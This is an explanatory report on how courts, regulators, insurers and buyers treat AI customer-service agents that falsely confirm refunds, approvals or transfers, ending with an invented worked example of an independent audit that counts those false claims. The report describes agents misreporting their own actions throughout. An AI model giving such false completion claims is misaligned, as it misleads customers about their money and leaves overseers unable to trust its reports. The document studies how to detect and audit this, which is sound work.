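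A false "Your claim has been approved" message is likely to cause larger losses than a false refund message, because people act on it. A homeowner whose insurer's AI agent approves a $9,000 roof repair may hire a roofer that afternoon. The insurer could reply that the policy excludes the damage or requires written approval, and a court would have to weigh those terms against the message. The homeowner could easily prove the loss with the roofer's invoice.

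The two sides would need different evidence:

| Disputed point | Customer's evidence | Company's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent said | Screenshot or saved chat | Full transcript |
| Whether the money moved | Bank or card statement | Payment ledger |
| Whether anyone approved | The agent's message | Approval records for the whole period |
| Whether reliance was reasonable | An ordinary question in an official channel | Warnings, contract terms, signs of manipulation |
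| What the customer lost | Invoices, fees, missed deadlines | Proof of a later payment |

A vendor's test report is relevant to only one of the five points in Moffatt, whether the company was careless. Air Canada might have done better on that point if it had shown that somebody tested the chatbot. But a report that the agent handled 990 of 1,000 trial refunds correctly can't show what happened to the refund in dispute. And if the customer sues under a contract, having been careful is usually no defense.

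### California's AB 1609

California's law on customer-service chatbots takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationally and protects customers whose account address is in California. According to the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), such a business:

- must not present a chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled
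- must let customers request a person during business hours
- must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or to offer an appointment within one business day
- must make a good-faith effort to keep each later wait to 15 minutes and the total to one hour

The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Only public prosecutors can bring a case. Hospitals are exempt for most of their communications, as are consumer reporting agencies and some regulated phone and water services.

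The law does not require the chatbot's statements to be accurate, and it does not require logs or tests. An agent could repeatedly confirm refunds falsely without breaching it, although other consumer laws remain in force. The law also would not have helped the Facebook user with the invented case number, because that user lives in Washington State.

It could still apply to one kind of false confirmation. If an agent says "I'm transferring you now" but makes no transfer, the customer may wait for a person who never comes. Enough such cases would be evidence that the business made no good-faith effort. To prove this, a prosecutor would compare the time of each request in the transcripts with the time an employee joined, which appears only in the company's queue records. A vendor's report that the transfer button worked in a sandbox would not rebut the charge.

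CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the law would have given businesses five minutes rather than 15, and required a process for complaints from customers who couldn't reach a person. Prosecutors could have used these complaints to find where agents were announcing transfers that never happened, but the final law doesn't include the complaint process.

### The Dutch draft and European consumer law

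The Dutch consumer regulator ACM and the data protection authority AP published draft guidelines on customer-service chatbots on November 30, 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's *Vastgelopen in de chatbot?* (2026) lists five principles: tell customers they are talking to a chatbot, make it accessible to everyone, give correct information, provide effective contact with an employee when needed, and monitor the risks. Organizations can comment until January 11, 2027, and a final version will follow, later than the fall 2026 date ACM had expected.

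The draft isn't binding, though press reports have sometimes made it sound like new law, and nobody will be fined for ignoring it. But some of the duties behind it are binding. A company that sells online must give customers a phone number and an email address before they sign, and an online platform's contact point can't consist only of automated tools. The EU's AI Act already requires providers to make clear that a chatbot is a machine.

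The third principle is the most relevant to false confirmations. Nieuws.nl's *ACM* (2026) reports that the regulators found chatbots sometimes give incorrect information, and Welingelichte Kringen cites research on municipal chatbots in which only one answer in ten was right. Falsely telling a customer "Your refund has been processed" would also go against the principle, because it gives incorrect information. But none of the five principles requires an independent test.

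Binding European law may be more useful to a regulator. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers misleading statements to consumers both before and after a sale. Under Article 12, courts or authorities can require a company to prove a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the company provides no proof or too little. A shop that couldn't produce a ledger entry for the $240 would be in much the same position as Air Canada without its fare table. An auditor would have to return a verdict of "undecidable", which could then count against the company.

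### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

People who say that Europe requires logs of AI agents usually cite Article 12 of the EU AI Act. It requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. According to Zhao and colleagues, this requirement has been delayed until December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

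An ordinary customer-service agent that handles refunds, orders and tickets isn't on either list. Annex III does cover systems that assess people's creditworthiness, or that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A bank's agent that decided loan applications could therefore be high-risk. If the agent only passes on another system's decision, the Article 12 duty would more naturally fall on that other system, and might not cover the message "your loan is approved".

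Even for high-risk systems, the EU AI Act mostly does not require outside assessment. Under Article 43, providers of nearly all Annex III systems, including those for credit and insurance, assess their own compliance, and only some biometric systems may need assessment by an independent body. When providers assess themselves, their own documentation can meet the requirement if it is complete and true.

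Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which build the most advanced AI models. The audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The law doesn't require audits of customer-service agents. It might cover the developer of the model inside a shop's agent, but an audit of that developer wouldn't examine the shop's refunds.

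### What American regulators have challenged

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought several cases over what companies claimed their AI could do. DoNotPay sold a chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's output matched a human lawyer's, and the final order in early 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but in a test cited by the FTC it was 53% accurate on general content. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold conversational agents as replacements for customer-service staff, over its claims about earnings, performance and refund guarantees.

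All three cases were about advertising, mostly to prospective buyers of the software. None established a rule about what an agent tells the buyer's customers, though the general ban on deceptive practices is broad enough to cover a shop that keeps confirming refunds it doesn't send.

A company must have competent and reliable evidence for an advertising claim before making it, but its own tests can be enough. A vendor that advertises a hallucination rate of 0.01% would need tests that measured what buyers take the figure to mean. If buyers think it covers false statements about refunds, a test of answers to general questions would be too narrow.

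### Banks and their supervisors

Banks are used to the idea that someone other than a model's builder should check it. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance called SR 11-7, which asked banks to have their models validated by people with no stake in the result and enough standing to be heard. Those people could work for the same bank as long as they were independent of the team that built the model, so their checks would have helped the bank's management more than its customers. The guidance was written for models that produce numerical estimates, such as a borrower's chance of default, and is an awkward fit for an agent that writes sentences about card freezes.

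European outsourcing rules are stricter about access. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. When a vendor's technology supports a critical or important function at a bank, DORA requires the contract to give the bank, its appointed auditor and the supervisor unrestricted rights to inspect the vendor. This requirement might cover an agent that moves money or blocks cards, but it is unlikely to cover one that only answers questions about opening hours.

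DORA allows a bank to use an independent evaluator, but does not require it to use one or to measure false confirmations. The European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines on outsourcing allowed banks to use certificates and audit reports from vendors, but not to rely on these alone over time for critical functions.

Record-keeping duties are of limited help in proving that an agent did what it said. European investment firms, for example, must keep records for at least five years of conversations meant to lead to a trade. Those records would include an agent's confirmation of an order, whether true or false, but keeping them doesn't oblige anyone to compare the confirmation with the trade.

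### Insurers

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording to general liability policies that excludes harm from generative AI. The wording comes from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms for the industry. The exclusion changes little for a missing refund, because general liability policies cover injuries, damaged property and a short list of wrongs such as defamation. Financial losses from bad service belong under professional liability or a special AI policy, so a shop should check those policies for exclusions.

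In May 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on cover at Lloyd's of London, developed by a company called Armilla, for losses from AI tools that underperform. Armilla tests the tool first to set a baseline. If a chatbot gave correct answers 95% of the time at the start and later only 85%, the policy could pay for the resulting losses. An agent that was bad from the beginning would have a low baseline, so its ordinary mistakes wouldn't trigger the cover.

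Insurance comes closest to requiring outside evaluation, and that requirement is purely commercial. A vendor's own report is a poor substitute because the payout depends on the difference between two measurements. The insurer needs the same test at both dates and can't let the vendor choose the first score. AIUC also connects its certificate to insurance. In either case the test has to include the ledger, or a rise in false confirmations could look like stable performance until customers began to complain.

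### What buyers can put in a contract

A corporate buyer can demand nearly any terms, but under standard ones, *service credits* (discounts for poor service) usually depend on whether the software was running. The buyer may get no credit if an agent is online all month but falsely confirms 500 refunds.

Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a vendor that handles personal data for another company to allow audits by that company or an auditor it appoints. Because this right exists to check data protection, a vendor could object if the auditor used it to count missing refunds. The contract should therefore give the buyer a separate right to check the agent's claims.

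The contract also has to identify the product. Zhao and colleagues examine six claims that companies commonly make about their agents, including "The deployed agent is the one we documented." Checking that claim requires records of live runs that identify the model, the versions of its tools, and controls such as the approval step, all of which must match the documentation. A vendor can't yet rely on official templates for this. A 2026 draft on documentation from NIST, the US standards institute, covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work, so a vendor could follow it without mentioning the $200 approval rule.

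Zhao and colleagues say that anyone claiming an evaluation proves something about an agent should name the version tested, compare the result with a trivial baseline, and rerun the evaluation on a fixed version. Even then, they do not think it is possible to show that the result will hold in a new deployment. A buyer could reasonably ask for these details before signing and require the vendor to repeat the test after installation.

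Useful contract terms for false confirmations include access to tool-call logs, an audit by someone the buyer chooses, permission to show the findings to insurers, and a credit for each false confirmation rather than each hour of downtime. No public survey appears to show how many contracts for customer-service agents contain these terms. A bank or an airline can probably negotiate most of them, but a small shop that accepts the vendor's terms online can't.

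### Banks and payment networks

Card disputes are decided one transaction at a time. In the United States, a customer who paid by credit card can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, but must write to the bank within 60 days after it sends the first statement showing the charge. Visa and Mastercard also have a dispute category for refunds that a merchant promised but didn't send. Federal protection for debit cards mainly covers unauthorized transfers and banking errors, so a debit customer depends more on the card networks' rules.

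A false confirmation can use up this time. If the agent says in the third week that the refund is on its way and repeats it in the sixth, a patient customer may not contact the bank until the right to dispute has expired. The saved chat would help explain the delay and might support a claim against the shop for the lost right. The bank will want to see the order, the promise and whether a credit arrived, none of which a vendor's test report can supply.

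When an AI agent shops for a customer, the bank may see what the agent spent but not what the customer authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). No rule yet settles who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions. One official, an enforcement attorney from New York, told the panel at a banking conference in November that in their opinion the AI provider should.

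The industry's answer is to keep signed records of what the shopper told the agent to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, calls these records *mandates*. If the shopper authorized shoes for up to $100 and the agent spent $300, the bank could compare the mandate with the charge. Visa and Mastercard have their own systems for identifying shopping agents to merchants.

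A mandate wouldn't settle the $240 refund, because the shop's agent acts for the shop, and the missing permission is a supervisor's. But the same principle applies. Zhao and colleagues quote a draft internet standard under which confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The draft's minimum log must record which action the agent requested, but it need not include details such as the recipient. If a shop's log similarly omitted the amount, it could show that somebody had authorized a refund, but not whether the sum was $24 or $240.

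### Where a vendor's report falls short

A report can be honest and careful and still be the wrong evidence. The reason varies with the reader:

| Reader | Status of what it requires | Main weakness of a vendor's report | When it may be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Binding law, applied to one dispute | It contains no record of this customer's refund | As part of the proof that the company took care |
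| Consumer regulator | Binding law, plus guidance | It covers the product, not what one shop told its customers | To support the vendor's own advertising |
| Bank supervisor | Binding law, plus guidance | The bank remains responsible for how it uses the agent | As one source among several |
| Insurer | Commercial terms | It may describe an old version | For a first decision on whether to offer cover |
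| Corporate buyer | Commercial terms | The vendor tested it with different tools and policies | To choose which products to try |
| Customer's bank | Binding law and network rules | The vendor can't see whether the credit arrived | Hardly ever |

A vendor can easily fix some of these weaknesses by rerunning its tests on the current version, connected to the shop's own tools. But the shop has to provide the missing ledger, because more testing can't replace it.

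A claim of negligent misrepresentation requires a duty of care, and a vendor that wrote a report for the shop may not owe one to the shop's insurer or corporate clients. If they rely on the report and lose money, they may have nobody to sue. Accountants and engineers deal with this by signing a *reliance letter*, in which they accept responsibility to a named reader. A vendor could do the same. An insurer that asks for a letter might also learn whether the vendor trusts its own figures, since a vendor that doubted them would be slow to sign.

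The vendor's report is adequate for many agents. An agent that only answers questions about opening hours would have to go well outside its job to falsely confirm a refund, and the shop can check its answers by reading them. The vendor's report is also adequate for a legal duty that concerns only the agent's words. For example, AB 1609 may require a chatbot to disclose that it is artificial, and a prosecutor can repeat the vendor's test for this by opening the chat window.

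## How an independent evaluation would be carried out

No published standard explains how to count an agent's false confirmations, so an evaluator would have to combine several. The closest model comes from auditing. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the IAASB, the board that writes international auditing standards, covers checks on almost anything other than past financial statements. NIST published two relevant voluntary drafts in 2026. The first, introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers automated tests of language models and agents and is partly meant for outside evaluators. The second, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, offers a four-stage method for designing a custom assessment.

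Other guidance is less relevant. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for measuring AI, leaves agent evaluations out of its guide and refers readers to NIST's first draft, among other documents. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and Lai, 2026) tested a framework for outside evaluators on two real systems, but one tagged business documents and the other allocated housing.

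The retailer, numbers and results in this example are invented. The retailer requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above $200. In March, its agent makes 30,000 claims that an action was completed or approved. A group of insurers pays an outside firm to find out how many of these claims are false.

### Agreeing on the rules

The evaluator reads a few hundred conversations and the agent's list of tools, and finds five kinds of claim. "Your refund of $240 has been approved and processed" counts as two claims. Before looking at any records, the evaluator follows the method of Zhao and colleagues and fixes how it will judge each kind:

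| Claim | Number in March | Deciding record | Who writes it | Time allowed | The claim is true if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund sent | 12,000 | Payment ledger | Payment processor | 10 business days | A refund for that order and amount has succeeded |
| Order canceled | 9,000 | Order database and delivery scans | Retailer and delivery company | 5 business days | The order is canceled and nothing has shipped |
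| Ticket opened | 4,000 | Ticket system | Outside ticketing company | 1 hour | A ticket exists for that customer and problem |
| Callback promised | 2,000 | Phone log | Phone company | The promised time, or 2 business days | Somebody called the customer |
| Supervisor approved | 3,000 | Approval system | Retailer | Before the agent's message | An entry covers that order and amount |

The rules also have to cover awkward cases. Here, if a refund is still pending on the tenth business day, the agent's claim counts as false, because the agent said "processed". *Agentic AI in the Contact Center*, a guide from the call-center software company UJET, suggests testing such rules by having two reviewers apply them separately, then rewriting any rule that leads to different verdicts.

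ISAE 3000 requires the criteria to be neutral and available to the report's readers. A rule that counted a refund request as a refund would probably not be neutral. The standard also forbids the auditor to accept a change in the terms of the work without a reasonable justification, or to disregard evidence obtained before the change. The vendor therefore can't ask for a looser definition of "processed" once it has seen the first results.

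### Getting the records

The vendor supplies the transcripts, but the evidence for judging them should come from someone else. The retailer's finance department gives the evaluator a read-only login to the payment processor, and its other departments arrange access to the order, ticket, phone and approval records. According to the IAASB, evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from outside the company under review and when the auditor obtains it directly. The evaluator therefore queries the payment processor directly instead of accepting a spreadsheet of refunds.

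Approvals are harder to verify because the retailer writes the only record of them. The evaluator can ask for a login and the system's history of changes, but still can't rule out that somebody added an approval later. ISAE 3000 also requires a written statement from the retailer that it has handed over everything relevant, though the statement can't replace the records.

The retailer might refuse to give the evaluator access to the ledger. If the evaluator expects that a refusal would prevent it from reaching a conclusion, the standard prohibits it from accepting the work as an assurance engagement. The evaluator may also need an outside specialist in payment systems, and would have to check the specialist's competence and objectivity. The IAASB has amended its rules on outside experts for engagements that begin on or after December 15, 2026 (IAASB, 2026).

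### Finding the claims in the transcripts

A program, probably a language model with written instructions, lists the claims in the March transcripts. To measure its mistakes, two people separately label 500 conversations chosen at random, including some in which the program found nothing. If they find 400 claims and the program listed 388 of them, it missed 12, or 3%.

At that rate, the program would miss about 900 claims over the whole month, and nobody would check them. If one in ten were false, there would be 90 more false confirmations, which would raise the overall rate by 0.3 percentage points. The evaluator therefore checks the 12 missed claims against the records, adds their wording to the program's instructions and measures again on a new sample.

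The program can also list a sentence that isn't a claim. For example, "I can cancel the order if you like" has no matching cancellation, so it would look like a false confirmation. A person should read every apparent false confirmation before the evaluator counts it.

A language model won't necessarily find individual claims better than a simple phrase search. In Advani's check of how failed conversations ended, GPT-5 matched a human reviewer on 83.5% of the sample, less often than the phrase search did. That was a different task from finding claims, so the evaluator has to measure the error on the retailer's own conversations.

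### Matching in both directions

Another program compares the claims with the records. Zhao and colleagues recommend doing this in both directions, which identifies claims with no matching action as well as actions with no matching claim.

In March, 11,928 of the 12,000 refund claims have a matching refund. The ledger contains 11,990 refunds made with the agent's login, so 62 have no matching claim. When the evaluator looks into them, it finds that:

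- 30 went through although the agent had told the customer that the refund failed
- 20 came from employees who had used the agent's login
- 12 were for the wrong order or amount, which explains 12 of the false confirmations

A search that started only from the claims would have missed the first group. The second group shows why the agent should have its own login. Zhao and colleagues give a similar example, where a mail gateway recorded four emails from an account but the agent's log contained only three. A person might have used the same account, so the auditor couldn't tell who had sent the fourth.

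The matching program can also be wrong. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing their method by planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some of the records and counting how many verdicts are correct, though they haven't done this themselves. The evaluator can run this test on a copy of the March data. If it plants 100 false refund claims and the program finds 93, the program needs more work.

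### Placing test orders

By placing test orders, the evaluator can check directly whether the money arrives. UJET recommends asking the agent to process a return and then inspecting every system it touched. The agent passes only if each system shows the right change, with no duplicate or orphaned records. Banerjee adds that the evaluator should write down in advance which records must stay the same.

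The evaluator's staff place 200 orders during March through 40 customer accounts, using their own cards and addresses. They ask the agent for refunds, cancellations, tickets and callbacks, including some refunds above the $200 limit. They then check their bank statements and the retailer's records.

Neither the vendor nor the customer-service team knows which accounts belong to the evaluator. According to ISAE 3000, telling a company the details of planned checks can make the checks too predictable. One senior manager at the retailer keeps a sealed list of the evaluator's accounts in case the fraud department blocks one. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes a program that also keeps its test data hidden, but its first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and video, not customer service.

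The evaluator can also use the test orders to check whether the retailer and the vendor have handed over complete records. All 200 test conversations should appear in the transcripts, and every refund that reached the evaluator's cards should appear in the ledger. If only 196 conversations appear, somebody has lost or removed four, and the evaluator should assume that real customers' conversations are missing too.

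Some faults are too rare to wait for and too disruptive to cause in the live system. The evaluator tests these on a staging copy, which has the same model, instructions and tools but moves no real money. It creates five situations:

- The processor refuses the refund and returns an error.
- The processor makes the refund, but its reply never arrives.
- The request times out before it reaches the processor.
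- The tool reports success without sending the refund.
- No supervisor answers the approval request.

If the agent claims success in the second case, the evaluator should report the claim separately as unsupported, even though it happens to be true. The fourth case tests the retailer's software more than the model.

Test orders are better for finding faults than for measuring how common those faults are. Even if all 200 live orders went well, the true failure rate for such orders could still be as high as 1.5%. Real customers also make a different mix of requests, so the evaluator leaves the test orders out of the published rates.

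Repeating the same few tests adds less information than running the same number of different tests, because an agent that passes a task once will often pass it again. In a February 2026 report on the statistics of AI evaluation, NIST used data on 22 language models to show that generalized linear mixed models often measure the uncertainty in such results more precisely than current methods.

### How many claims to check

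*Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, from Britain's audit regulator, the FRC, explains that auditors use samples because they can rarely test everything. Software can check many of the agent's claims in full. If each refund claim can be linked to an order number, a program can compare all 12,000 with the ledger almost as easily as 1,000. *AS 2315*, an American auditing standard from the PCAOB, defines sampling as testing less than 100% of the items, so a full match isn't a sample and has no sampling error, though mistakes in extracting and matching the claims remain.

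A sample makes sense when a person has to read each record. Suppose the retailer's supervisors type the approved amount into a comment field in no fixed format, and checking one approval takes five minutes. Checking all 3,000 would take 250 hours, while a random sample of 600 would take 50.

The right sample size depends on what the evaluator wants to show. If it expects to find no false claims, it can calculate how high the true rate could be without showing up in the sample. At a true rate *p*, the chance that *n* random claims are all true is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence, which is about 3/*n*. For 3,000 claims:

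(1 − 0.001)^3,000 ≈ 0.05

If the evaluator finds no false confirmation in 3,000 random claims, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. The same calculation gives 59 claims for a limit of 5%, which matches an auditors' table reproduced by Patron Accounting (2026).

That limit applies to all claims together. A random sample of 3,000 from the whole month would contain only about 300 approval claims. If none of those were false, the limit for approvals would be about 1%. To get a limit of 0.1% for approvals, an evaluator would have to check nearly all of the month's approval claims.

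If the evaluator expects to find some false claims and wants to estimate the rate, it needs a different formula. For an expected rate *p* and a margin of error *e*, at 95% confidence:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

Measuring a rate near 1% to within a quarter of a percentage point (*p* = 0.01, *e* = 0.0025) requires about 6,100 claims. If the result only has to describe March, about 5,100 are enough, because the sample would be a sizable part of the month's 30,000 claims.

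A contract may set a maximum error rate, and a sample's rate can fall just below it by chance even when the true rate is above it. The IAASB says an auditor may need to do more work if, for example, a test finds errors in 9% of cases and the criteria allow 10%. If the insurers allow 1% and a sample of 6,000 claims has a rate of 0.9%, the true rate could be about 1.1%.

### When suspicious conversations get more checks

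The evaluator can save time by using a text classifier to flag suspicious-looking conversations and checking more of those. In Advani's benchmark test, flagging 5% of conversations caught 51% of the false confirmations, and flagging 20% caught 89%. But the evaluator then has to correct for the uneven sample.

Suppose a program couldn't search the retailer's order system, so a person had to check each cancellation claim by hand. The classifier flags 900 of the 9,000 claims. The evaluator checks 450 of the flagged claims and 450 of the other 8,100, and finds 54 false claims in the first group and two in the second.

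1. Each flagged claim in the sample stands for two (900/450), so the 54 false claims represent 108.
2. Each of the other claims stands for 18 (8,100/450), so the two false claims represent 36.
3. The estimated total is 144 false claims out of 9,000, or 1.6%.

Dividing the 56 false claims by the 900 checked would have given 6.2%, almost four times too high. The margin of error is roughly 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for an ordinary random sample of the same size. The improvement is modest, and a quarter of the estimate depends on two claims. But the evaluator still has to check the unflagged group, because otherwise it couldn't estimate how many false confirmations the classifier had missed.

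### Reporting the rates

The evaluator can't finish before mid-April, because refunds promised on March 31 have ten business days to go through. The results below assume that the final version of the evaluator's program found every claim.

| Claim | Checked | False | Undecidable | Rate if every undecidable claim were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund sent | All 12,000 | 60 (0.5%) | 12 | 0.6% |
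| Order canceled | All 9,000 | 27 (0.3%) | 18 | 0.5% |
| Ticket opened | All 4,000 | 48 (1.2%) | 12 | 1.5% |
| Callback promised | All 2,000 | 100 (5%) | 400 | 25% |
| Supervisor approved | 600 of 3,000 | 6 (1%) | 12 | 3% |

The overall rate of false claims is about 0.9%, but claims about callbacks are false ten times as often as claims about refunds. The evaluator should therefore give a separate conclusion for each type of claim, which ISAE 3000 allows. The evaluator should also give the margin of error for approvals. With six false claims in a sample of 600, the true rate is probably between 0.4% and 2.2%, before allowing for the undecidable cases.

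The 400 undecidable callbacks were due in a week for which the phone log is missing. Leaving them out would make the result look more certain than it is, but counting them all as broken promises would be unfair to the agent. The last column shows the worst case, in which all 400 were broken, so readers can judge how much the missing log matters.

The report should also separate the agent's faults from the retailer's. In 70 of the 100 missed callbacks, the agent never scheduled a call. In the other 30, the agent scheduled the call but an employee ignored the entry. A better model could prevent only the first kind of failure.

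Under ISAE 3000, an evaluator who lacks evidence that could matter to readers must either give a qualified conclusion, which says that the result holds "except for" the problem, or give no conclusion. The evaluator might therefore state the rates for refunds, cancellations, tickets and approvals, but not for callbacks.

Readers also need to know how thorough the check was. The standard distinguishes *reasonable assurance*, where the auditor gives a positive opinion, from *limited assurance*, where the auditor does less work and states only whether anything it saw suggests a significant error. An evaluator who reports that "nothing came to our attention" may have looked at very little.

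### Naming the version and testing again

The report has to identify what the evaluator tested: the model and its version, the agent's instructions, its tools, the software that connects those tools to the retailer's systems, and the refund policy. If the vendor released an update on March 17, the evaluator should give separate results for the parts of the month before and after the update, because a good monthly average could hide a fault that began with it.

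IAASB notes that a conclusion about a process normally covers only the period examined and offers no view on whether the process will keep working. The contract should therefore specify which changes require a new test. UJET advises repeating tests after a change to the model, instructions, company policy or product catalog, and rerunning a set of past failures every month. For this retailer, the terms could be:

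| Change | What the evaluator repeats |
|---|---|
| New model or instructions | All test orders and fault cases, then a full match of the next two weeks' claims |
| New or altered tool | Fault cases for that tool and a match of the claims that depend on it |
| New policy, such as a higher refund limit | The rules for a verdict and the approval claims |
| No known change | A full match every quarter, in case a supplier has changed something without notice |

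Once the programs work, repeating the matching takes little effort. Placing test orders and reading approvals take more, so the evaluator should repeat them only after changes that could affect their results.

### Protecting customers' data

To check a refund, the evaluator needs the order number, amount, status and date, but not the customer's name, address or purchases. Zhao and colleagues recommend that independent records contain only the fields needed for the verdict, with limits on who can see them and how long they are kept. The program that extracts claims has to read whole conversations, so it should run on the retailer's computers and pass on only the claims.

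This conflicts somewhat with good auditing practice. ISAE 3000 requires enough documentation for an experienced outsider to understand what the auditor did and found, and forbids the auditor to discard it early. The evaluator can satisfy both aims by keeping the claims under random reference numbers while the retailer stores the list linking those numbers to customers. The evaluator should keep a hash of the list so a later reviewer can tell whether anyone has altered it.

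### The vendor's reply and the customers' money

The evaluator should show the vendor and the retailer the list of apparent false confirmations before publication and give them perhaps ten business days to respond. They may know something the evaluator doesn't, for example that some refunds went through a second payment processor. IAASB allows the auditor to ask the company to examine a problem and correct its figures. The evaluator can change a verdict if a reply includes a ledger entry. If a reply only objects to the rule, the evaluator should leave the result unchanged and print the reply next to it in the report.

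The vendor may also say that a false confirmation was a one-time glitch. Under ISA 530, the auditing standard on sampling, which the FRC publishes in Britain, an auditor may treat an error in a sample as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only with further evidence that the error doesn't affect the rest. Otherwise, the six false approvals in the sample of 600 stand for about 30 in the whole month.

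The evaluator tells the retailer about each false claim as soon as it is confirmed, so that the retailer can send the missing refund and an explanation without waiting for the final report. A later refund doesn't change the published rate, because the agent's message was still false when the customer read it. The retailer should also contact customers whose cases the evaluator couldn't decide, since some of them may be waiting for money.

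Full matching lets the evaluator identify the affected customers. If it had checked only 1,000 refund claims and found five false ones, it could estimate that about 60 customers were affected but name only five, and the retailer would have to search for the others.

### Publishing the result

ISAE 3000 requires a written report with an addressee, but it doesn't require anyone to publish it. The right to publish therefore has to be in the contract from the start. Adapted from the standard's list of required contents, the report would include:

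- who asked for the evaluation, who paid for it and who was responsible for the agent
- the version tested and the dates covered
- the rules for each kind of claim
- what the evaluator checked, including sample sizes and the measured extraction error
- the rates, with undecidable cases shown separately
- records that were missing or that the retailer refused to provide
- the vendor's reply

An evaluator that uses only parts of ISAE 3000 can't claim to have complied with the standard. Compliance also requires professional ethics rules and a system of quality control, which a small AI testing firm may not have. Such a firm can still describe its method and let readers judge it.

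### What a small business could afford

A shop whose agent makes 300 claims a month doesn't need most of this procedure. It already has a login to its payment processor and can usually export its transcripts. At two minutes per claim, an employee could check all 300 against the records in ten hours. Checking a random sample of 59 would take about two hours. If all 59 were true, the shop could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the claims were false, though that could still mean a dozen false claims among the 300.

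The owner can also place a few test orders with a personal card after each update. UJET says its test of a return takes about twenty minutes. The company has an interest in making its tests look easy, but almost any shop can afford a single purchase and refund.

Measuring the extraction error, building a staging copy and hiring an evaluator would probably cost more than the shop could save. If the shop wants some independence, it could ask its accountant to choose the 59 claims and look them up. An insurer or customer would have more reason to believe the accountant's result than one from the employee who manages the agent.

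### Claims that nobody can check

Some claims can't be checked against records because the agent doesn't specify what it did. "I've passed your feedback on to the team", for example, might refer to a ticket, an email or nothing at all. The retailer could solve this by forbidding such phrases unless the agent has opened a ticket and gives its number.

A claim can also be about what a person was thinking. The approval system can show that a supervisor clicked "approve" on a $240 refund, but, as Zhao and colleagues point out, no record shows what the supervisor understood. A supervisor who clicks through 200 requests an hour leaves the same entry as one who reads each case, although the speed of the clicks would be worth reporting.

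The evaluator also cannot rule out that the agent acted through a route nobody monitors, such as an old tool for issuing store credit. The evaluator can ask for a list of all the agent's logins and compare it with the tools in the agent's configuration, but would miss any login absent from both.
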